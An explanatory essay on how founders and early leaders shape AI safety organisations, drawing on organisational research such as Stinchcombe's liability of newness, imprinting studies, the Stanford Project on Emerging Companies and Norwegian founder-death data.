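# Founders and early leaders of AI safety organisations: credibility, recruitment and institutional design

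## What these organisations are and why their first leaders might matter

AI safety organisations study, test for or oversee the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The oldest of these organisations date from around 2000, but most of those that now advise governments or test new AI models are only a few years old. A new organisation has no track record, so developers, ministers, funders and job applicants deciding whether to deal with it have little to judge it by besides its leaders and the rules they have announced.

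A founder starts an organisation, sets its first aims and rules, and makes its first hires. An early leader runs a new organisation in its first years but may not have created it. Ministers or officials, for example, normally create a government institute and then appoint someone to run it. It is easy to give founders and early leaders too much credit when an organisation does well, because a capable founder often arrives at the same time as a large grant, a supportive government or a burst of public interest in AI, and any of those might have produced much the same result under someone else.

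### Four kinds of organisation

An independent research group chooses its own questions and is funded by grants and donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, is an early example. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Such a group can begin work without anyone's permission, but nobody is obliged to read what it produces.

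Evaluators test AI systems for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. One evaluator is METR, a non-profit whose researchers measure how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. A government institute may run similar tests with the authority of a state. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Finally, some companies that build AI began with public commitments to safety. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, and several of its former staff started Anthropic in 2021. Such companies have models and money that the other bodies lack, but they also have a commercial reason to loosen their commitments later.

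It is hard for the founders of these organisations to tell whether their work is succeeding. A new restaurant finds out within months whether people want its food, but a group that works to prevent an AI catastrophe will most likely see no catastrophe this year even if its work is worthless. Its leaders have to rely on indirect measures, such as citations, funders' enthusiasm and whether developers adopt their methods, all of which can improve without any reduction in the risk. A poor leader can therefore last a long time, and because good leaders have trouble proving that they are good, people judge them by reputation for much longer than they would in an ordinary business.

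Outside bodies also depend on the companies they examine. Developers control the models, and much of the access evaluators get is voluntary. A developer can refuse access, or offer a few days with a version that doesn't show the behaviour the evaluators want to study. Both sides know that an evaluator risks losing future access if it publishes an embarrassing result.

Pay also affects recruitment, because AI companies want to hire most of the people who can do this work, and their offers often include shares. A charity or civil service department cannot match that, so it has to offer something else, such as the mission, good colleagues, a leader people want to work for, freedom to publish or a say in policy. AI companies with safety commitments can pay well, but this makes it hard to tell which of their staff came for the commitments.

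### Trust, recruitment and lasting practice

Claims that someone "built a great institution" are hard to check unless the success left visible evidence. One kind of evidence is outsiders' trust, which they show by what they let the institution do and how they respond to its findings. Did a developer let the evaluator test a model before release, how early, and with which safeguards switched off? When the evaluator reported a problem, did anybody fix it or delay the launch? Access alone is a poor measure, because a developer may grant it most readily to the evaluator least likely to embarrass it. In the extreme case, known as capture, an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. Access is much better evidence when the evaluator also has a history of unwelcome findings that somebody acted on.

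The most useful evidence about recruitment is who joins, what they gave up to do so, and whether they stay. Headcount is less informative because it mostly tracks the budget. A researcher who leaves a company and takes a large pay cut to join is stronger evidence of the organisation's appeal than a graduate who had no other offer, and the evidence is stronger still if the researcher is there two years later.

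Lasting practice takes the longest to observe, because it can be judged only after the leader leaves. Suppose a director insists that every report list both the tests that worked and those that did not. While that director is in charge, staff may only be obeying. If a successor keeps the habit through a budget cut and a complaint from a large developer, it has become part of the organisation. Many AI safety bodies have not yet changed leaders, or have done so only recently, so most of the evidence on this outcome has to come from older institutions.

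### Why new organisations fail

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave the standard account of the difficulty in his essay *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reissued 2000). He coined the phrase "liability of newness" for the higher risk of failure that organisations face while they are young. By organisations he meant bodies with continuing work and fairly specific purposes, such as an army or a political party. That definition would exclude a campaign committee for a single candidate and, by the same reasoning, an AI working group that exists to prepare one summit.

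Part of Stinchcombe's explanation is that people in an old organisation learn a job from whoever held it before, while people in a new one have to invent the job and work out how it fits with everybody else's, according to a passage from his essay on the web page *Liability of Newness*. He also pointed to the awkwardness of relying on strangers, the need to assemble resources quickly and the lack of routines for doing work or rewarding those who do it well. The risk applies to new forms of organisation as well as new examples of old forms, according to *Social Structure & Organizations*, an outline of the essay by the podcast Talking About Organizations. A new law firm can copy other law firms, but the first people to run a state laboratory for testing AI models had no earlier one to copy.

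The trouble with strangers helps to explain why a founder's acquaintances matter. Trust, for the sociologist Granovetter (2005), in *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes*, means confidence that others will do the right thing even though their incentives point clearly the other way. He argued that it arises, when it does, inside a social network, and that people fall back on those they know when information is subtle and hard to verify. Information about whether an AI safety group is any good is both. A founder who already knows people at the developers, in government and among funders can borrow trust that a stranger would have to earn from nothing. (This cuts both ways, since the same friendships may make hard findings awkward to publish.)

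Whether young organisations do fail more often has been hard to measure. Some studies found a low risk in the first months, then a rise, then a long decline. Researchers called this pattern the "liability of adolescence" and attributed it to a honeymoon period in which a new organisation lives on its starting resources until they run out. That explanation fits a research group with a two-year grant rather well. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, suspected that the low early risk was an artefact of the data, because earlier researchers had mostly used official registers and a venture that collapses in its third month may never register.

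They therefore used a panel survey that caught people at the very start. Interviewers screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find those who had just begun to set up a business, then went back to them every year until 2011. That gave 1,030 usable ventures, of which about half ended within the six years. The monthly risk of failure was highest at the outset, at about 3 per cent, and had halved by the fortieth month, with no honeymoon. (The paper gives the peak as 0.031 in one sentence and 0.026 in another. Either is well above the 0.018 that earlier researchers had found among registered firms in Munich.)

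The more interesting result is about what lowered the risk. Of all the things founders brought with them, only money and work experience in the same industry made a detectable difference, and the effect of the starting money vanished once Yang and Aldrich took account of money that came in later. Five years in the industry went with a 10 per cent lower risk of failure. General management experience did nothing measurable, and neither did having started other companies or having worked with one's co-founders before. What founders did afterwards mattered more:

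| What the founders did after starting | Fall in the risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Signed an agreement on who owned what | 46% |
| Joined a trade association | 38% |
| Retained an accountant | 32% |
| Retained a lawyer | 30% |
| Registered with a government agency | 27% |
| Wrote a business plan | 26% |

All of these associations except the one for registration remained statistically significant when Yang and Aldrich put every activity into one model. They also controlled for whether the venture was making money.

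The table is not a reliable guide to what founders should do. Owners who can see that a business is going well have more reason to pay a lawyer, and controlling for cash flow removes only some of that problem. The firms were also tiny. The median founder put in about $700 in the first year, and more than half of the ventures had a single owner. Still, the general pattern suggests that a founder's CV does not by itself determine how a venture fares. Knowledge of the specific field helped, general seniority did not, and writing down who owns what was associated with the largest fall in risk in the table.

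Newness also comes with other handicaps. Abatecola, Cafferata and Poggesi (2012) traced how later scholars derived separate liabilities of smallness, adolescence and ageing from Stinchcombe's idea, and a new research group with four staff is small as well as new. *The social structure of new venture funding* (2002) links the liability of newness to the unequal distribution of resources within an industry, and calls this a "differential" liability. Newness is much less of a handicap for an institute that opens with a government budget and a prime minister's backing than for three people with a small grant, and anyone who ignores this when comparing their leaders will overrate the one with the budget.

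### Legitimacy, and credibility as a signal

A body that wants to inspect other people's products needs money, routines and general acceptance that inspection is its proper job. This acceptance is called legitimacy, and Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, sorted it into three types by its basis.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. For example, a developer that gets competent free testing from an evaluator has a reason to support that evaluator. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, such as the belief that it is right for someone other than the manufacturer to check a dangerous product. Cognitive legitimacy rests on the organisation being easy to understand and eventually taken for granted. Most people take air accident investigators for granted, but many still ask what an AI safety institute is for.

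A first leader can build pragmatic legitimacy fairly quickly by being useful to developers, and moral legitimacy by being visibly independent of them. Being taken for granted mostly takes time. The two quick routes can conflict. Keeping a company's secrets wins the company over but makes outsiders suspicious, while loud public criticism does the opposite. Outsiders probably learn a good deal about the organisation from how its leader handles the first such conflict, because they have so little else to go on.

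Credibility is how far outsiders believe what a person or organisation says and expect them to keep their promises. It is different from legitimacy. People may believe a private laboratory's test results without thinking it should have the power to block a product, and a regulator may have the right to block a product even if engineers do not respect the judgement of anyone who works there.

How could a leader's name make a new body credible before it has done anything? Imagine a funder who thinks that 20 per cent of new AI safety groups are sound, meaning that they will do competent work. The funder cannot observe soundness. What the funder can observe is whether a respected senior researcher has joined. Suppose that sound groups land such a hire 60 per cent of the time and unsound groups 15 per cent of the time. Out of 100 new groups, 20 are sound and 12 of those get the hire. The other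 80 are unsound, and 12 of those get it too. So among groups with a respected senior hire, half are sound:

P(sound | hire) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.50

The hire raises the funder's estimate that the group is sound from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. For a group without such a hire, the estimate falls to about 11 per cent, because 8 sound groups and 68 unsound ones failed to get one. If sound and unsound groups made such hires at the same rate, whether 60 per cent or 15 per cent, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent however famous the recruit.

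The hire is evidence only because sound groups make such hires more often than unsound ones. This is presumably because the senior researcher looks into the group before joining, can tell good work from bad, and has a reputation to lose by choosing badly. If any of these conditions fails, the evidence is weaker. If funders start to reward famous names and unsound groups respond by paying to recruit them, so that they get the hire 45 per cent of the time, the hire raises the funder's estimate only to 25 per cent. A second respected hire would raise the estimate from 50 to 80 per cent if that person had judged the group independently and joined sound and unsound groups at the same rates as the first. If the second person joined because the first one had, the hire adds almost no evidence. People in AI safety often know each other, so the number of impressive advisers a group lists may overstate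 how many judged it independently.

The example also separates two things that people confuse when they praise a founder, namely how much a leader contributes to a group and how much the leader's presence tells outsiders about its quality. The hire is good evidence that the group is sound even if the new recruit does no useful work there. A leader unknown outside the group gives outsiders no such evidence, even if they improve the group enormously. When an organisation with a famous head does well, the head may have caused the success, or may have recognised and joined a group that was going to succeed anyway.

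### How a first leader's choices might last

The claim that founders matter beyond an organisation's early years is called imprinting, and it too goes back to Stinchcombe's essay. Most scholars now use the definition from a 2013 review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik. Under this definition, an organisation goes through a short sensitive period when it is unusually open to influence. During that period it takes on features that reflect its surroundings, and those features persist even when the surroundings change.

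All three conditions have to hold. If a secretive institute opens during a scare about leaked models, its continued secrecy is not evidence of imprinting while the scare lasts, because the institute may simply be responding to present conditions. The case for imprinting becomes much stronger if the institute stays secretive after the scare has passed.

Path dependence is easily confused with imprinting. In path dependence, each step makes it harder to change course, and the first step may be a trivial accident. An evaluator that picks a file format at random and then stores five years of results in it has a path dependence problem. Imprinting doesn't require this growing difficulty. A habit can survive because newcomers learn it from existing staff and nobody thinks to question it. The difference matters to a new director who wants to change something, because an imprinted habit may be easy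 to drop once somebody notices it, whereas the obstacle in path dependence is the difficulty of switching.

Even if an organisation's features reflect its surroundings, its founders select which of the available models of organising to adopt. Any environment contains far more of these than one organisation can use, and founders tend to choose those they know. Lee and Battilana, who assembled data on more than 700 founders of social ventures in 2013, proposed that founders carry imprints from earlier workplaces and build these into what they start, even when that means departing from the accepted template. One feature that researchers have followed over time is a founder's employment blueprint, the model of why people stay, how work is coordinated and whom to hire.

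Marquis and Tilcsik wrote that a major transition can open a new sensitive period after an organisation's founding, so early leaders who founded nothing may also have a lasting influence. The optical firm Zeiss is an example. Carl Zeiss opened his workshop in Jena in 1846, but the physicist Ernst Abbe, who arrived twenty years later, worked out the theory that let the firm design microscopes by calculation instead of trial and error. In 1945 the firm's technical drawings and patent documents disappeared, and the American army took 77 of its most important staff west, where they started a second Zeiss firm that again organised its product development around science. The practice survived the loss of the documents, though the same people were still there to carry it on.

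*Leadership in Administration* (1957), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick, helps explain what has to happen inside an organisation for a leader's ways to last. It distinguishes an organisation that is only a tool, which people discard when a better one comes along, from an institution, which its members and supporters value for itself, beyond what its task strictly requires. Selznick thought the real work of leadership was to turn an organisation into an institution. Staff who value their organisation in this way will turn down better-paid jobs and defend awkward principles, but they may also defend the organisation at the expense of its purpose. Selznick's earlier study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency that built dams and promoted farming, described how the agency won local support by letting established farm interests into its decisions, and how those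 interests then changed what it did. An evaluator whose staff love it and whose survival depends on the goodwill of developers could also drift from its purpose without anybody deciding that it should.

Max Weber, writing in Germany in the early twentieth century, was concerned with what happens when a leader leaves. He called authority charismatic when it rests on followers' belief in one person's exceptional qualities, and considered it inherently unstable because that person will eventually depart or die. Followers whose careers and livelihoods depend on the enterprise want it to continue, so they look for ways to make the authority routine. The leader may name an heir, the staff may choose one, or the authority may pass to an office that anyone can hold after the right procedure. For an AI safety body, these arrangements include terms of office, a process for appointing the next director,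 and a policy on publishing bad news that is written down rather than known only to the founder. Weber's account also implies that a founder who settles every dispute in person may look very effective but leave behind no procedures that work without them.

### Do founders do the work, or does everyone else?

The main objection to imprinting is that it credits founders with what others did. On this view, founders choose from the options available at the time, so two different people who started the same kind of organisation in the same city and year might have built nearly the same thing. After the founders leave, whatever persists does so because later staff maintain it.

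*Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) studies a venture whose three founders all left within a year of its start, which makes it a good test of whether founders' influence lasts. An earlier version of the research, in De Cuyper's doctoral thesis *Doing Good while Making Profit* (2016), identifies the venture as The People's Supermarket, a food cooperative in London that opened in May 2010. One of the researchers volunteered there about two days a week throughout 2014, took 120 pages of notes, and carried out 24 interviews with founders, staff and members.

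The founders agreed that they wanted an alternative to the big supermarket chains, but on little else. One cared mostly about politics, another about healthy food for the neighbourhood, and a third wanted to prove that such a shop could succeed commercially on a high street. They took the idea from the Park Slope Food Cooperative in Brooklyn, where only members may shop, but opened theirs to everyone because British grant-makers worried about social inclusion. This supports the objection, because the founders changed a central rule of the model to satisfy funders before the shop had properly begun.

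After the founders left, members maintained and redefined the shop's "social" character. De Cuyper describes three steps. First, people projected their own motives onto the shop, some wanting a community, some a cooperative that gave everyone a vote, and some a campaign against food waste. Next, they argued about these at monthly meetings until they reached a rough shared understanding. They then made that understanding part of the shop's routine through votes, open management meetings and self-appointed groups, including one that toured local breweries and came back with a business case for selling beer. When money ran short, one supporter handed over £20,000 she had inherited from her mother, a clear example of what Selznick described as people valuing an organisation for itself.

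Later members did much of the work, as the objection predicts, but they had joined because of what the founders had announced. The thesis treats this attraction as the link between the founders' imprint and everything after it. The founders' lasting influence was on what sort of people joined and what they argued about, much more than on particular policies. For example, members debated for a long time whether an ethical shop could sell cigarettes, and according to a former chairman, it started selling tobacco and alcohol because it needed the cash.

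The published article gives more weight to leaders than the thesis does. De Cuyper and her co-authors describe members passing on the original imprint from below, and then a second round of imprinting after the founding period, which the venture's new leaders and the outside environment also shape. They call the result a "sedimented" imprint, in which the original layer remains but its function and expression change. This account seems fairer than the thesis's, but it is less comforting for anyone hoping to bind their successors, because an organisation may still profess a principle ten years later but use it for a different purpose.

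This case supports only limited conclusions. The researchers chose it because it was extreme. It was a flat cooperative with few formal procedures for hiring or training, and its members had unusual power. A government institute has a chain of command and civil service recruitment rules, and a successor there can change more by decision than any member of a food cooperative could. The fieldwork also began more than two years after the founders left, so the account of the early days relies on memory, a television documentary and a book by one of the founders. The larger problem is that nobody can know what three other people would have built in London in 2010. To learn how much founders matter, researchers need to compare many organisations that started in similar conditions under different founders.

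## Statistical studies of founders and young organisations

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies came close to that comparison. Starting in 1994, researchers at Stanford's business school followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley that shared a labour market, a pool of investors and a legal system. They asked the founders what kind of organisation they had meant to build, then tracked which firms prospered. The project provides the main statistical evidence that a founder's early ideas about staff still matter years later, but some of its best-known results are based on only a handful of firms.

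### The Stanford project and its five blueprints

Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) complained in *The Road Taken* that most earlier research on how organisations manage their staff had looked at long-lived organisations or single cases, neither of which reveals much about the early years. The researchers began with 100 firms and added about 75 more in 1995. To qualify, a firm had to be no more than ten years old, have at least ten employees, and work in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, or medical and biological technology. By 1996 the median firm was seven years old and had 89 employees, according to slides for *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*, an MIT Sloan course that taught the project's results.

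Research assistants interviewed each chief executive, who named the founder best able to describe the firm's origins. They asked that founder whether he or she had had an organisational model or blueprint in mind at the start, and asked the chief executive a parallel question about the present. The answers differed along three dimensions: why people would stay, whom to hire, and how to coordinate and control the work. With three options for each of the first two and four for the third, there were 36 possible combinations, but many founders clustered in just five. The final paper from the project, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, gives these counts for the 156 firms with complete interviews:

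| Blueprint | Why people stay | Whom to hire | What controls the work | Firms founded on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills for the task at hand | Peers and shared culture | 49 |
| Commitment | Belonging to the company | People who fit in | Peers and shared culture | 11 |
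| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills for the task at hand | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills for the task at hand | Direct supervision | 5 |

The other 70 founders had mixed blueprints. The MIT slides quote one founder who favoured commitment and wanted a firm that "people would only leave when they retire", and an autocratic one who described the deal as "You work, you get paid."

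Founders gave these accounts from memory, often several years later, and may have tidied them up. Hannan and colleagues had one good reason to trust them, which came from earlier work on the same firms. The blueprint the founder remembered predicted how much administration a firm had at the time of the interviews, whereas the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If people had been adjusting their stories to fit the firm as it then was, the chief executive's answers should have been the better predictor. The result is also direct evidence of imprinting, since the founder's ideas apparently shaped the firm's administration more than the current chief executive's did.

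The five types are less solid than they look in the table. The researchers derived them from the interviews, and in 1996, with 100 firms, they had found only four, one of them called "factory". The earlier papers also grouped firms that almost fit a type with the type they most resembled. Hannan and colleagues stopped doing so, partly because the differences in performance were larger when they isolated the pure cases. Choosing a classification partly because it strengthens the results makes chance differences more likely to look significant.

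### Changing the blueprint and replacing the founder

The researchers tracked the firms until June 2001, through the technology boom and into the crash. Because the sale of a start-up can be a success or a rescue, coders who did not know a firm's blueprint read press reports of each acquisition and graded it from 1 (abject failure) to 5 (acclaimed success). The researchers counted a firm as failed if it disbanded, vanished without trace or was sold with a grade of 1 or 2. Of the 154 firms in this part of the analysis, 28 failed.

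Hannan and colleagues then compared firms whose chief executive had a different blueprint from the founder's, firms that had appointed an outsider as chief executive, and firms where both were true. Every row below uses the 63 firms where neither was true as the comparison group. The figures for stock-market value cover only the 42 firms that listed their shares during the study.

| What had changed | Firms | Risk of failure | Monthly growth in stock-market value |
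|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 33 | About 3.3 times as high | 5% lower |
| Outsider as chief executive only | 18 | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Both | 42 | About 3.1 times as high | 3% lower |

These estimates take account of industry, revenue, venture capital and market conditions. Neither kind of change had a detectable effect on a firm's chances of listing on the stock market. (The MIT slides list a lower chance of listing among the effects of changing the blueprint, but the 2006 paper did not find one.)

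The study is thin evidence that a firm can replace its founder safely, though people usually cite it as proof that a firm can do so as long as it keeps the founder's way of treating staff. Only 18 firms hired an outsider and kept the blueprint, and the published estimate for them is compatible with anything from a four-fifths cut in the risk of failure to a more than fourfold rise. An outsider could have been as disruptive as a new blueprint without the study detecting it. The 42 firms that hired an outsider and also changed the blueprint are better evidence that replacing a founder is safe, since their risk was no higher than that of firms that changed only the blueprint. The researchers also mention, without giving the details, that a founder's departure from the top job did no harm once they had allowed for changes of blueprint.

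Why might a new blueprint do damage? *Labor Pains*, a 2001 article by Baron, Hannan and Burton on the same project, traces part of the harm to resignations. More people left after a change of blueprint, the departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, and the firm's performance then suffered. The researchers put this down to disenchantment among the old guard. It would also explain an oddity in the table. Growth in market value fell by more when the blueprint changed under existing leaders than when an outsider arrived too, perhaps because staff feel more betrayed when the people who made them a promise are the ones who break it. (The gap between 5 and 3 per cent is too small to put much weight on.)

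The obvious alternative explanation is that firms made the changes because they were already in trouble. Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that firms sometimes moved to tighter controls under pressure from investors during a cash squeeze, and quoted Hannan as saying that changes were often a way to cut costs. A firm in that position is more likely to fail whatever it does about its staff. Hannan and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring the change before the failures happened and controlling for industry, revenue and age, the only predictors of a change they found. But they could find no revenue figure for 32 per cent of the monthly records and had to treat those as zero, so they may have missed many cash squeezes. The changes probably caused part of the tripled risk and existing trouble the rest, but the shares cannot be determined from this study.

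Rigoglioso also reported that firms which changed their blueprint ended up with stock valuations nearly six times lower. The paper gets that multiple by compounding a 5 per cent monthly gap for three years. But its own estimates imply that about 2 per cent of any gap (measured in logarithms) closes each month, which reduces the multiple to roughly 3.6.

### Which blueprint did best?

Hannan and colleagues compared the other blueprints with the engineering firms, the largest group of a single type. None of the firms founded on the commitment blueprint failed, and in any given month a commitment firm was about three times as likely to go public as an otherwise similar engineering firm. After going public, star firms did best, with market value growing about 6 per cent a month faster than that of engineering firms, while the market value of autocracies grew about 5 per cent slower.

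None of the 11 commitment firms failed, but this could be chance. Overall, 18 per cent of firms failed, and 11 firms with average risk would have had about a one in nine chance of no failures. The result on listing is statistically stronger, though it rests on the same few firms. Rigoglioso writes that bureaucratic and autocratic firms failed most, but the paper does not support this. Neither type's risk of failure differed reliably from that of engineering firms, and the estimate for bureaucracies was lower.

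The commitment result surprised people at the time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* noted that the blueprint was more often associated with large companies in stable industries, and that one might have expected star and engineering firms to do better in a place that depended on technical talent. Hannan and colleagues suggested that commitment worked because it was unfashionable. They argued that few Silicon Valley firms offered it and that it was costly to offer, so those that did sent an especially powerful signal.

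AI safety organisations compete for staff in a market like that of Silicon Valley in the late 1990s, when employees could easily leave a firm they disliked. Most people who can evaluate an AI model today can do the same. A safety group that recruits people to a mission resembles a commitment firm, and one that hires distinguished researchers and leaves them alone resembles a star firm. If changing a firm's blueprint is dangerous because senior staff resign, it should also be dangerous for safety groups. A group that recruited on a promise of open publication and then starts to restrict it may lose the people who cared most about that promise.

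The Stanford project's measures of success apply much less well to AI safety organisations. A stock-market listing tests whether investors expect profits, and a safety body has nothing equivalent. Survival is also an ambiguous measure, because an evaluator that keeps its blueprint, staff and funding for ten years has done well by the project's standards even if no developer changed a model because of its work. A government institute may also have little choice of blueprint, since civil service rules push it towards formal procedures from the first day. Hannan told Rigoglioso that bureaucratic and autocratic methods work better as a firm grows, but that switching to them from a star or commitment blueprint is dangerous. A small research group that expects to become a large evaluator faces this problem, and the project found no kind of transition that reliably avoided it.

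### When a founder dies

The timing of a founder's death usually has little to do with how the firm is doing, so economists have used it to study how much a firm depends on its founder. The working paper *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) started from records of every incorporated firm established in Norway between 1999 and 2007 and kept the 16,127 that had a majority owner at the start and at least one employee by the end of the first year. In 205 of these, the majority owner died before the end of 2010.

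Founders who die are older than average and usually richer, so Becker and Hvide matched each firm that lost its founder to a similar one that started in the same year and whose founder lived. They then compared how the two changed after the death. Firms that lost their founder became about 25 per cent less likely to survive and twice as likely to go bankrupt. Four or five years later they showed no sign of catching up, although Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery.

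To separate the effect of losing a founder from the shock of losing any boss, the researchers compared the deaths of founder chief executives with those of other chief executives. The founders' deaths did much more damage to their firms. Even a death in the chief executive's immediate family hurt the firm more if the chief executive was the founder. Incompetent heirs did not seem to be the reason, because firms with a relative among the first owners coped better than the rest.

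Most of these firms were tiny, so the result might not apply to larger ones. In the working paper, the effect was strong in firms with five to eight employees, but the researchers could not detect it in the largest fifth, and it was weaker in firms more than seven years old. The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), is more reliable because it covers nearly 1,500 deaths. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, it defines an entrepreneur more broadly, as anyone who held at least 10 per cent of the firm at the start. With the larger sample, Becker and Hvide found an effect in larger start-ups too. Small firms tended to close, while larger ones survived but shrank, with sales about 60 per cent lower on average. Start-ups more than eight years old also suffered a serious setback.

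This is the strongest causal evidence available that founders matter to young organisations, but it only covers losing a founder without warning. It doesn't show which traits made these founders hard to replace. It is also compatible with the Stanford finding that founders could leave the top job without harm, because the firms in that study were much bigger, many had venture capitalists on the board, and a founder who steps down can spend six months briefing a successor.

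If sales collapse when a founder dies, the founder was valuable but had also built an organisation that could not run without them. In mature companies, losing the founder may even help. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study of 53 American listed firms in which share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose when that executive was also the founder, presumably because investors thought the founder had stayed too long.

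A small AI safety group whose director personally holds the relationships with funders and developers is probably as exposed to losing its leader as a small Norwegian firm. The Norwegian founders owned their firms as well as managing them, so when a firm lost its founder, ownership also had to pass to somebody else. A charity or government institute has an important advantage here because nobody owns it, and its board or minister can appoint a new director within weeks, though the new director may not win the developers' trust as quickly.

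### Founder control and the value of a firm

Keeping a founder in charge also has drawbacks. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) argued that founders face a dilemma, because the people whose money and skills would make a company grow want a say in running it. His first example was Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997. Within two years Cirne had hired fifty people and given investors three of the five seats on his board. The board then replaced him with a professional manager, who sold the company for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have done as well himself, but he still regretted losing control. When he started his next company, he funded it himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

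Wasserman tested whether the pattern was general using annual surveys of 6,130 American start-ups in technology and life sciences from 2005 to 2012. He scored each firm from 0 to 2, with one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held more than half the board seats. About half of the firms took part more than once, and his main test compared each of these with itself at different times. This removes the influence of anything fixed about a firm, such as the quality of its original idea.

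Each extra point of founder control was associated with a valuation about 15 to 18 per cent lower at the latest round of investment, by Wasserman's coefficients. He reports the reduction as 17.1 to 22.0 per cent, but those figures are how much higher the valuation is with one point less control. The pattern was similar in industries that needed a lot of capital and those that needed little. It did not appear in firms up to two years old, and became clear from the third year onwards.

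Wasserman sometimes writes as though founder control lowers a company's value, but he also says that his tests do not assume which causes which. A company that is doing well can attract investors who then demand board seats, in which case success would lead to founders losing control. Comparing the same firm at different times does not solve this, because its prospects change too. Only 10 to 20 per cent of invited companies responded each year. The timing is probably the most useful part of the result. In the first two years, companies whose founders stayed in charge were not detectably less valuable, which fits Wasserman's view that founders have the right skills for developing a first product but often the wrong ones for running the company afterwards.

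The finding on timing might help an AI safety body decide how much power to leave with its founder, because an evaluator also grows from a few people inventing a test into an organisation with contracts, security rules and a payroll. The finding on the cost of founder control is harder to apply. In a company, a founder who keeps control for personal satisfaction does so at other shareholders' expense. A safety body's founder may be keeping control to stop funders or developers from softening the work, and a board member who brings in AI industry money could make the body less useful even as its budget grows. But a founder who merely likes being in charge will give the same reason, and outsiders will have difficulty telling the two apart.

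### Should researchers lead research bodies?

Universities are a better guide than start-ups to whether the head of a research body should be a distinguished researcher. Amanda Goodall, a British management scholar, studied them in *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities* (2009). She used citations to measure the scholarly accomplishment of the heads of British research universities, and compared this with their universities' later results in the government's periodic assessments of research. On average, a university's research performance improved more after it had appointed a more-cited scholar as its head.

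If the best universities had the most eminent heads at a given time, that would be weak evidence that eminent heads improve universities, because the best universities can hire whom they like. Goodall's comparison of leaders with later performance partly addresses this problem. But a governing council that picks a famous scientist has probably already decided to put research first, and it may hire more professors and build more laboratories whoever is in the job. Later improvement could therefore come from that decision rather than from the appointment.

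Goodall suggested, based on interviews with university heads, that scholars respect a leader who has done research, and that such a leader is better at recognising good research and sets a higher standard for it. Both reasons apply to an AI safety research group, where the staff are specialists and the director has to judge work that has no market price. They apply less to an evaluator or a government institute, whose director may spend more time negotiating access with developers and explaining results to ministers than judging research. Universities also have finance departments, deans and long-established routines to support a head who dislikes administration, while a new group of six people has none of these. The evidence therefore supports choosing researchers to lead established research bodies, but does little to settle the dispute within AI safety over whether researchers make good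 founders.

### What founders bring from earlier employers

Founders can get their blueprints from former employers. One founder in the Stanford project said he had learned to treat staff like family at Hewlett-Packard, where Bill Hewlett still grilled hamburgers for employees at the company picnic. *Cultural Spawning*, a study in *Organization Science*, names the process by which founders bring a former employer's culture into a new firm. Lee and Battilana had earlier proposed something similar about social ventures.

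A new firm may resemble its founder's previous employer even if the founder brought nothing from it. The two firms are often in the same industry and hire from the same universities, and the founder may have joined the first because its habits already suited them. A convincing test has to compare the new firm with others of the same age and industry whose founders came from elsewhere. Even then, it can show only that founders carry habits from one firm to the next, not whether those habits are good.

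The practices founders carry over from previous employers matter in AI safety because people who start new organisations often come from AI companies, universities or government. A founder from an AI company may bring good engineering and a habit of secrecy, while one from a university may bring open publication and a relaxed attitude to deadlines. Founders of ordinary start-ups usually have no quarrel with how their old employer treated its staff, but some people leave AI companies in protest and may set out to build the opposite of what they left. Funders and job applicants can easily learn something about how a founder plans to run an organisation by asking which of their last employer's practices they mean to keep.

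### The missing failures

All of this research depends on which organisations the researchers could observe, and the problem is worse in the success stories that people tell about great founders. Imagine 100 new bodies, half with domineering founders and half without, that turned out like this:

| Founder | Triumphs | Middling results | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domineering | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
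| Not domineering | 2 | 33 | 15 | 50 |

An author who wants to know what makes a great institution studies the seven triumphs. Five of them had domineering founders, so the author concludes that a new body needs a forceful leader who overrules people. This leaves out the 45 failures, which have closed and which nobody writes books about. Counting them would show that 60 per cent of bodies with domineering founders failed, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

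The author has not got everything wrong. Domineering founders in this example really do triumph more often, 10 per cent of the time against 4 per cent. What the seven cases hide is the price. Choosing a domineering founder adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a triumph and 30 to the chance of failure. If a middling result counts as zero, the choice pays only when a triumph is worth more than five times as much as a failure costs:

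0.06 × (value of a triumph) > 0.30 × (cost of a failure)

A funder with grants in forty small groups might accept those odds, because one great success could make up for many closures. A government setting up its only AI safety institute has much more to lose from a failure, since it may not get the political support to try again.

The Stanford project has a milder form of the same bias. It included only firms that had reached ten employees and still existed when the researchers drew up their lists, and Yang and Aldrich found that the risk of failure is highest right at the start. Suppose a firm built on loyalty either establishes that loyalty in its first year or fails. The 11 commitment firms in the sample would then be the ones that had established it, and their perfect record would be weak evidence of the odds for a founder about to try the same approach.

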